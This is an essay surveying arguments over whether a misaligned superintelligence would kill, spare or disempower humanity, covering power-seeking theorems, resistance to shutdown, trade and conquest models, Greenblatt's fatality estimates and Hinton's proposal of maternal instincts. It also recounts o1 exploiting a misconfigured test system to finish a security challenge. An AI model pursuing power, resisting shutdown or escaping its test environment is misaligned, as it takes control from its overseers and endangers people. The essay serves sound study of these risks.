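In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues against the hope that an indifferent AI would have no reason to bother us. Living things store a lot of energy, and Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun offers far more in total, but the AI would take the sunlight and also burn the forests, as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI never attacked anyone.

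Soares also thinks the AI would see us as a threat, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might be able to fight the first. He expects that killing us would be easier than watching all of us forever.

Optimists point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn the same material into anything more useful to us. The number of horses fell sharply when cars arrived, and the horses that remain are here because some people enjoy having them around, whereas an indifferent AI wouldn't enjoy having us around.

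The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Burning the forests would speed up its development only slightly. Even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious trouble from humans very unlikely by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter agreed, noting that several superintelligent police officers for every person would take little more energy than keeping that person alive.

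Christiano took the side effects of industry more seriously. An AI building factories as fast as possible could wreck the climate long before it could enclose the Sun. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by roughly a month.

These numbers don't refute Soares if the AI gives human lives no value, as he assumes, because then even a trillionth more resources or a month saved is a reason to end them. But a small use for people, or a small risk in attacking them, could easily outweigh such gains. A small amount of care could too, but then the AI wouldn't be indifferent. Soares accepts that his argument covers only an AI that doesn't care about us at all, and he has separate reasons for expecting one.

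Christiano thought that billions of deaths were about 50% likely if AI took over, but he didn't think indifference was the most likely cause. He worried more about war between AIs. An AI in a close fight may lose everything by falling a few days behind, so it can't spare time to protect our climate, whereas an AI with no rivals could accept a month's delay. He also worried about weaker AIs, which might have to threaten or kill people to win. Soares expects a single AI to pull ahead so quickly that any such fight would be short. If Christiano is right, the most dangerous AI may be only somewhat stronger than we are, because we could still threaten it.

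### What can anyone prove about an agent with unknown goals?

Philosophers have questioned Bostrom's step from "useful for most goals" to "likely to be pursued". One of them, Dmitri Gallow, asks what an agent would do if its desires were picked at random. According to Clark, Gallow finds that it would lean toward keeping its desires and toward actions that leave it more choices later. But these are only leanings, and he finds none toward survival. He wouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent's choices would promote its survival.

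Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) has a result more favorable to Bostrom. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of several outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility and picks whatever has the highest expected utility. Since we don't know the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random, without favoring any outcome in advance or excluding any pattern of preferences except indifference between all the outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

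For example, suppose an agent can move to a room where it may choose outcome A or B, or to a room where it may choose A, B or C. If C is its favorite, it will take the second room. If A or B is its favorite, both rooms are equally good, so it picks one at random. If each outcome is equally likely to be the favorite, the agent takes the second room with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the other does and more. If the better position widens the agent's range of options in every direction, as extra energy or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

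In real choices, gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only one outcome and finds the others worthless prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers the first, which makes it certain to be satisfied instead of 5/6 likely. We can't say which position an unknown agent is more likely to prefer without knowing more about what such agents tend to want.

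The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would give an agent reason to seek such power, unless it would do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks the thesis may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many comparably strong agents, where bids for power are risky and seldom succeed. His results therefore apply best to the kind of AI that Soares and Yudkowsky fear, one that can outmatch everyone else combined.

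An AI can also have more power without our having less. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over it because the others would agree to any topping they asked for. But the example depends on nobody insisting on anything, and people would insist on keeping their sunlight. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, so he hasn't shown that they will seek power over us.

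In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an argument for catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is much more than showing that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

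Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, often cited as proof that AIs will resist shutdown. The theorem counts ways of assigning rewards to situations. In a simplified version, an agent can switch itself off or settle permanently in any of nine other states. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the ten states, the highest one falls on a state other than "off" nine times out of ten, and in those cases the agent would rather stay on.

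Thorstad suggests adding a region he calls Dreamland, where an agent can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If 90 of 100 states are in Dreamland and rewards are assigned at random, the highest reward falls there 90% of the time. By the same counting argument, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see that the 90 states are much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent would resist shutdown. Thorstad makes the same point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He has many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his values weren't chosen at random.

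These objections succeed against the counting argument, but they give little comfort if the AI really is indifferent. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about other people, a reason an indifferent AI lacks. He mainly argues that companies are unlikely to build such an AI. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons, though Dung's professor would have given the same answer. Thorstad's point about degree still applies to an indifferent AI, because even if power would help it achieve its goal, a modest amount may be enough.

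### Is space big enough for everyone?

The biophysicist Gregory Stock doesn't expect AI to compete with us for the Earth. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, he writes that humans live in a thin, wet film on the planet's surface, while machines do best in a cold vacuum. He thinks AI would prefer space, which has far more room and energy. Some effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, also argue that the solar system is big enough for a superintelligence to leave us alone.

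Yudkowsky's reply, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), is a calculation. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres and is *d* = 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres from the Sun. It catches as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, while the Sun's light spreads over a whole sphere, so the Earth's share is

*πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>*

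An AI that encloses the Sun would lose this fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky says that Arnault won't give you $77 if you ask for it. He can easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to.

Commenters pointed out a few things the analogy leaves out. Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, so a guess that he would spare a little for somebody would have been right. He also couldn't give $77 to each of eight billion people, which would total more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare sunlight for. And we would be asking to keep something we already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift.

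All of this matters only if the AI cares about us at least slightly. Yudkowsky meant only that wealth doesn't make people give to causes they have no interest in. He adds that an AI that did want to keep us wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

An AI bound for the asteroids would first have to get to space, and the mines, factories and power stations are all on Earth. It would probably begin by building here, so Christiano's worry about the climate applies from the start.

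An AI might not want all the sunlight, just as plenty of people stop working once they have enough. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he thinks training for this produces persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the text.

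This shows that o1 was persistent at its task, but not that it wanted anything beyond that task. An AI could work tirelessly to cure a disease and then stop. Yudkowsky's better argument is that a single AI with unlimited wants would be enough to use up the sunlight, and that a lazy AI might even build a tireless one to work for it. We could rely on modest wants only if every superintelligence had them, or if the modest ones restrained the rest.

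### Would it pay to trade with us?

Economists have known for two centuries that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this law of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
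| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns in the six hours it takes to make 10 hot dogs, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make the same number. So Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and they swap 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and the trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five. If Freedonia is a superintelligence and Sylvania is humanity, it seems we should be fine.

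The law assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing whatever happens. It shows that there is some price at which both sides gain, but not that the weaker side can live on it. Suppose a machine can do a clerk's daily work for five cents' worth of electricity. Nobody will pay the clerk more than five cents a day, which isn't enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many of them the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People who own land or shares could live on the income if the AI respects their property.

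Trade might not protect people, because an AI could gain more by theft. Freedonia saves one hour each time it trades. Suppose it could save five hours each time by seizing Sylvania's land and putting its own machines there, and that the conquest took 100 hours. Conquest would save four more hours per round than trade, which would make up for that time after 25 rounds. Yudkowsky cites the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have traded with the people there, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Soares makes the same point about human bodies, which an AI could take apart once it knew how to build better trading partners from the atoms.

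The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful, even though he assumes an AI that gives human welfare zero weight. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If a government can punish the AI for stealing, it buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only some of the zinc, because people who lose too much will move to a rival's territory.

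If people can't leave, the AI has to decide between stealing everything now and taxing them indefinitely. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything today, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later year from people who have lost the will to produce, and *T* what it could collect every year in tax. Let *δ* be its patience, the value today of a unit of zinc next year. It prefers taxation if

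*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the AI taxes people if *δ* is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and he warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire. Even an AI that can rob people only once might pay them in advance, because people who expect a robbery will otherwise produce only what they need to live. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

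But Thompson's AI can't choose to replace people. Suppose it could spend 200 units of zinc this year on machines that then produce 90 units every year, using the land and energy that people now use. With *δ* = 2/3, taxing people is worth 120 units in total and replacing them is worth −20, so the AI keeps them. With *δ* = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and replacing is worth 610, so the same patience that protects people from plunder would give the AI a reason to get rid of them.

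Thompson's argument therefore works only while human output is worth more to the AI than what it could do with our resources. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that an AI might have better uses for its mind than making zinc. But an AI that can build simple machines to make zinc doesn't have to use its mind for that. He only briefly discusses an AI that doesn't need our output, suggesting that people could bribe it to do less damage, but it's hard to see what they would offer it.

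Thompson and Christiano also disagree about whether rival AIs are good for people. In Thompson's model, rivals protect people because anyone can leave one AI for another. Christiano fears that rivals will destroy the climate while rushing to defeat each other. Both could be right, depending on whether the rivals compete for human workers or fight over energy.

### Does coexistence depend on equal power?

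Stock thinks that even a fairly dim AI would see how useful humans are. He imagines one tricking people into building power stations, making chips and mining rare earths, a job he considers too messy for robots, while they believe it is their own idea. He points out that we are already doing this, and cheaply, so he sees little reason for an AI to get rid of such good servants.

Stock then describes how an AI could exterminate people. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots to run the factories and learned to depend on AI for everything else, then switch itself off everywhere at once. Stock tells this story to make extermination seem pointless, but by the time of the shutdown, the robots have learned to do everything that humans now do. The AI would therefore no longer need human labor, which is his main reason for it to keep people alive. It might still find us worth studying,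 since information is useful for most goals, but it wouldn't need eight billion of us for that.

Other optimists point out that powerful animals often live beside weaker ones. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone, although they would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and that the wolves keep other predators away. Humans could probably wipe out bees, but we look after them because they pollinate our crops. We mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Criminal gangs also divide up territory more often than they fight to the death.

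The gangs depend on roughly equal power, since each holds back because the other can hurt it. A superintelligence would have little to fear from us once it was firmly in control. Before then we could do it real damage, which gives it a reason to bargain but also, as Christiano noted, a reason to strike first. (Why rational parties sometimes fight even when a bargain would suit both is a separate problem.)

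Bees survive beside a much stronger species because we can't yet pollinate crops as cheaply ourselves. An AI that got better at engineering every year would steadily look for ways to do without us, whether or not it meant us any harm.

Plankton are safe from us because we have little use for the water they live in. Most loggers care no more about rainforest animals than about plankton, but those animals live on land that people want, and many species have died out. Our indifference has become more dangerous to other species as we have found uses for more of the planet. The number of species we coexist with doesn't show that coexistence is normal, because most of them have never had anything we wanted, and the count leaves out those we have driven to extinction.

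Optimists can rightly reply that an AI clever enough to kill everyone could also find an easy way to work around us. But for an AI that gives our lives no weight, the choice depends on whether working around us for as long as we exist would be a greater burden than the effort and risk of a single attack. While it still needs our factories and our weapons still threaten it, it may well be better off leaving us alone.

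## Would a very small amount of care be enough to save us?

An AI that no longer needed our factories or feared our weapons might still leave us alone if it cared about us slightly. Caring slightly means having a real motive to help humans but devoting only a tiny share of its resources to it, such as a billionth or a trillionth. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives a billionth of it to charity gives one cent every two hundred years. An AI that commanded whole galaxies might keep us alive by giving us the same fraction of its resources.

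### What would it cost to spare us?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research imagines a misaligned AI that has seized power and is building as fast as it can, first on Earth and then in space. For this AI, the main drawback of keeping people alive would be delay. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. For a patient AI, he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything it could ever reach.

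A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later gets less territory. A ship leaving today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away, and each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer. Removing a layer one light-year thick from a sphere of that radius takes away a share of

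*3 × 1 / (1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>*

A year's delay therefore loses about one part in five billion, and a month's delay a twelfth of that. Christiano noted in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that if AI advances as fast as MIRI expects, the delay would be hours or days, so the AI would lose even less by sparing us.

How much the AI preserves depends on how much of its resources it is willing to use. The option that needs the least is to scan people's brains and run their minds as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. Keeping our bodies alive would take more, and preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth. So an AI that cared just enough to save us might boil the oceans while we sat in shelters, or keep us only as software. Greenblatt doesn't count the software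 option as death if the person agrees to it, or would agree after thinking it over. Many people would count it as death, and one reader of his notes suspected that many religious people would dread it more than dying.

### A small share can be a high price

Another reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending even a small share of your resources on it. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth five cents, you buy only peaches, rather than filling one percent of your pantry with apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but still prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping humans.

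An AI could care enough about us to give up our solar system but not enough to delay its expansion for long. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each lost star as a loss of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would give up our solar system to keep us alive. But about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and if each has 100 billion stars, a year's delay would lose it around 80 billion stars. It would therefore delay for only about an hour to save us. To delay for a month, it would have to value each of us at nearly one star.

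Greenblatt replied that he means a motive that gets its share of the budget however large the budget is. He thinks people have such motives, since hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth in exchange for a galaxy, or wipe out an alien species to get its planets. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter wouldn't have one. Such an AI would have no reason to favor the creatures that already exist. So although sparing us would take few resources, that helps only if the AI cares about existing creatures in something like the way we do.

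### Is a little kindness likely?

Christiano and Soares debated this question in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. The essay holds that broad sympathy for other minds is part of human inheritance, and that an AI won't arrive at it just by being intelligent. Christiano accepted this but objected to a stronger message he found in Soares's writing, that an AI would care so little about us that it would use us for our atoms. By "kindness" he meant giving some weight to what existing weak creatures want for themselves.

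He began with humans, the only intelligent species we can examine, and thought they collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the wishes of weaker creatures. That estimate seems safe, since a millionth of the world's yearly output is a little over $100 million and wildlife charities alone spend more than that. As he read them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it odd to be so sure that AI will be a million times less kind than humans.

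He also pointed out that humans want a jumble of things. If an AI does too, there are many chances for at least one of its wants to concern us, and one is enough for slight care. Evolution and training also wouldn't select strongly against a motive that takes so few resources to satisfy, so no obvious process would reliably remove it.

Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that might have made us kind. For example, our ancestors traded favors, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. He thought another kind of mind was unlikely to repeat such a history. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if ten different things each made us a bit kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and an AI that learns from human writing and is rewarded for acting kindly has some of its own. He found one counterargument compelling, which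 was that evolution shaped us while we were too dim to notice when kindness put us at a disadvantage, whereas companies keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thought this continued training would remove kindness only if kindness was a handicap in training.

We can't infer from one example how common kindness is, but the example does make it hard to be nearly certain that an AI will have none. Soares summarized the argument fairly when he said that seeing kindness once might start you at a 50% chance that an AI will have some, and the peculiarities of human history might bring you down to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

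Soares replied that caring takes many forms and few of them leave people well. He agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on us in precisely the right way, the people now alive might have an enjoyable future. But it might instead use those resources to grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful wishers would be alive and well afterwards. It's also unclear what it should do for a baby, whose wishes haven't formed yet. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than obey its wishes or leave it alone. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship.

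A commenter on the essay gave a more everyday example. He hates factory farming and would spend a large part of his money to end it. He wishes chickens well, but he wouldn't mind a future without them.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes noticing whether your help is welcome. If the creatures we're helping hate what we're doing, we try something else. He imagined aliens wondering whether the humans approaching them will murder them. One alien points out that the humans would gain nothing by it and seem slightly nice. Another insists that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second alien misunderstood how people behave. An AI could avoid killing humans by respecting their ordinary wish to run their own lives, without having to work out what they would want if they were perfectly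 wise.

Soares meant that people might agree to every step of a process and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen, which is a subtler problem than unwelcome help. He compared this to a teenager with the power to commit himself permanently to a silly philosophy. But the exchange changed his view a little, and he came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

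Christiano is more convincing about whether AI would kill us. Most humans don't want to die, and few facts about us are easier to learn, so an AI that gave any weight to our wishes would be unlikely to miss it. Soares is more convincing about what would happen to the survivors. Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of human cruelty, such as a taste for power over others or for watching its enemies suffer. He thought he might prefer that such an AI kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about us in ways that conflict with our own wishes, and disputed only the claim that it wouldn't care at all. An AI that cares about us in the wrong way could be worse than an indifferent one.

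Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this debate took place, doubted that an AI's kindness would last. He expected a superintelligence to outgrow ideas like "what humans want", much as the descendants of many religious people stopped caring what the gods wanted. They hadn't become any harsher, but they no longer believed in gods. A commenter replied that an AI that started with any kindness would avoid changing itself into something it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the change might horrify us but not the AI.

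### Care that goes wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) develop Soares's side of the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI picks up millions of small preferences from its training, including one for free people getting what they want. They expect the other preferences to affect how the AI acts on this one. Conservationists want to preserve nature, but if they could, many would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat other animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us.

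The supplement gives several examples of care gone wrong. In one, the AI decides that all living things count almost equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. In another, it turns all our brains into software, puts them in a simulated world and doesn't intervene. The first people to work out how to control that world become its dictators until the stars burn out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that an AI won't care about us even this much.

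A long list of ways for care to go wrong doesn't show that it probably will. The same kind of counting would wrongly predict that Thorstad's agents go to Dreamland. The two AIs in the examples also never ask anybody what they think of the arrangement, and Christiano regards asking as part of kindness. The argument about editing is more worrying because it applies even to those who care a great deal. For example, people neuter cats they love, usually for good reasons.

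### Could someone else pay for our survival?

An AI that didn't care about us at all might still spare us for a reward. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi supposes that a civilization like ours, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse, builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of its universe. It could then simulate many worlds on the verge of building AI, and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that took over but left its humans alone. An AI that had just taken over our world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it thinks the probability that it is in one is *p*, then by sparing us it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one, the Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. An AI that just wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare us if *p* is more than 1/11. An AI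 might also keep us to trade with real aliens. Yudkowsky himself sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

Soares doubts that enough worlds like ours succeed to trade for the survival of the rest. If our success depended on winning 75 coin flips in a row, only one such world in about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> would succeed, and everything the winners had wouldn't be enough to secure the losers a single star. The winners might also have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi replies that the odds look better if we count from 200 years ago rather than from today, when the outcome may be mostly settled. He also promises to contribute from his own share if he gets the chance. Competing offers are still a problem, since some distant trader might prefer frozen humans to living ones. The scheme also depends on the AI taking this sort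 of reasoning seriously, and nobody can guarantee that it will.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt turned these considerations into numbers, all of which assume that a misaligned AI has taken over. His notes give about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether because it cares or because someone will pay it. They give about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems expensive, or it might be in a race with other AIs that it can't afford to lose. It might also never get around to saving us, since people and organizations are terrible at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to whatever else they are doing. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

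*0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68*

Greenblatt also sees about a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, one for which it would spend over a thousandth of its resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to about 72%. He raises the result slightly further because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that the AI's industry kills a large share of humanity.

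A small amount of care protects us much less against other causes of death. If killing people makes a takeover safer for the AI, it has far more at stake than a month's delay, and some failed takeover attempts might also kill many people. Greenblatt also thinks an AI could actively want to kill us or change us beyond recognition, perhaps because people were such a large part of its training.

| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
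|---|---|---|
| **The AI's industry** | 15% | 10% chance that it kills a large share of people but not all |
| **The AI wants to kill or remake us** | 4% | 4% chance that it kills many people but not all |
| **The takeover itself** | 5%, if industry doesn't kill everyone | Kills about 25% of people on average, counting the cases where everyone dies |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

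*0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51*

or about half of the people now alive.

The 85% depends heavily on trade with distant buyers. When a commenter asked Greenblatt how much of his hope came from trade, he guessed 60%, with the rest from AIs that are just slightly nice. He later put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own at around 35%. If we leave out trade but keep his 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, the chance that slight care saves us from the AI's industry drops from 68% to 28%. He also raised his overall estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of us from about 25% to about 35%.

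A commenter on the notes accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%, with only 1% for care that comes from training. He reasoned that if developers knew how to make an AI really care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place. This is a serious objection, because a takeover is itself evidence that training went badly. Greenblatt thinks that a trace of care takes far less skill to produce than full alignment, and that ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to produce it. He may be right, but the arithmetic can't settle a question about how training works.

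John Clark Levin expects a sharper split than Greenblatt does between almost nobody dying and almost everybody dying. He thinks that if people saw the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that societies hold together until their defences fail and then collapse, as when hospitals overflow in a pandemic and deaths rise sharply. He compares the outcome to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the rest kill everyone on board.

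These comparisons are somewhat persuasive, but disasters sometimes kill an intermediate share of people. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin could answer that nobody directed the plague, whereas a superintelligence that wanted us dead could kill everyone. But an AI that wanted only power might have no reason to do that.

Levin's main figures don't assume a takeover. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. *Given* takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, and this is the figure to compare with Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show how he got it, but it's what you get if takeover happens only in the first two cases, and if about half of humanity dies in the second:

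*(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89*

On that reading, no takeover leaves almost everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, the figure would fall to about 70%. So part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may come from how likely each thinks such a takeover is, rather than from how deadly they think other takeovers would be.

All these numbers are judgements, including those calculated by multiplying other guesses, because there is no data on how often AIs spare people they have overpowered. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also doubts that people should act differently if the expected share of deaths is 25% rather than 90%, because even the survivors would have lost control of their future.

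### What would survival be worth?

An essay called *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI companies carry on as they are, people will probably survive but permanently have only a sliver of the resources that a superintelligence controls. Its picture of daily life is fairly optimistic. Farm animals suffer because people profit from keeping them in bad conditions, but a superintelligence would have no use for us, so it would gain nothing by treating us badly. Once it had set aside some matter for humanity, it could manage our share superbly with hardly any extra resources.

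However much our descendants learned, they could still never become the equals of the AIs in charge, because the matter they had could support only so much thinking. In the very distant future, when the stars had gone out, their small store of energy would limit how long they could last.

The range of care that would lead to such an arrangement is probably wider than one commenter on the essay suggested. The commenter thought it fragile because we would die out if the AI valued us a little less, and it would give us some real power if it valued us a little more. But by Greenblatt's figures, an AI might use anywhere from a trillionth to a thousandth of its resources to spare us, a billionfold range. The survivors would still have no way to make the AI go on caring. Competition could gradually eliminate this motive if AIs that devoted nothing to humans built more successors than those that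 devoted a little. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI could avoid this by securing its power first and being kind later, provided that keeping us alive in the meantime didn't make it lose the race.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of survival to life in a terrarium. In a footnote to the supplement, they write that even if the people inside were happy, it would be a tragedy to lose all but a billionth of the universe when humans could have filled the stars with life. Someone who mainly wants her children to grow up and grow old will see an enormous difference between a protected Earth and a dead one, but someone who counts all the people who could ever have lived will see almost none, since humanity loses practically everything either way. Matolcsi is drawn to both views. He would give up ten planets to save one Earth in a world that failed, although he knows this is a bad trade on the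 second view.

An AI could spare us by giving up a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, and we would also lose only a tiny fraction by waiting to build one. If each year of delay loses one part in five billion, then putting off superintelligence for a thousand years would lose about one part in five million. Losing control to an AI that cared about us only slightly would lose us nearly all of it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues for a long pause on much the same grounds, but concedes that the burden would fall on people alive today, who would give up the chance that AI might help them live far longer, for the sake of their descendants. If Greenblatt is right, though, about half of them would die in a takeover.

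## Can care for people be trained into AI?

In Greenblatt's scenario, the survivors would live because an AI happened to pick up some care for people in training, or because of a distant buyer. Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to train much more care into AI, and to do it deliberately. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers.

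### Hinton's mother and baby

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. This is the idea of instrumental convergence, and Hinton concludes from it that people can't stay in charge by dominating AI. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. The baby can't outwit or overpower her, but she gets up when it cries because she cares about it.

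A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, so Hinton also needs to explain why its care would last. He offered a reason at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. Dung's football fan keeps his goal for the same reason.

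But Hinton's argument applies to any final goal. An AI that cared about us in one of the warped ways Soares describes would have just as much reason to keep caring in that way. The argument makes it more important to get the care right at the first attempt, but it doesn't help anyone do so.

Hinton also said that only "most" of these AI mothers would keep their instincts. At a 2026 conference in Toronto, he added that only caring AIs could protect us from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. To do that, the caring AIs would have to be at least as capable as the rogue ones.

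A mother who cares about her baby overrules it all the time, and an AI that cared about us in the same way would probably overrule us too. The baby decides when its mother gets up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and what it may play with. We think this is fine because babies have poor judgement and will outgrow it, but humans wouldn't outgrow theirs. On a slide in Toronto, Hinton expressed the hope that AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which sounds a lot like McCoy's zoo with good staff.

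Hinton's example of a mother and baby may not be the only model of a less capable party controlling a more capable one. A client can direct a lawyer who knows far more law than she does. But she relies on courts and on other lawyers she could hire, and a superintelligence may face no comparable restraint. Hinton's example doesn't depend on outside enforcement.

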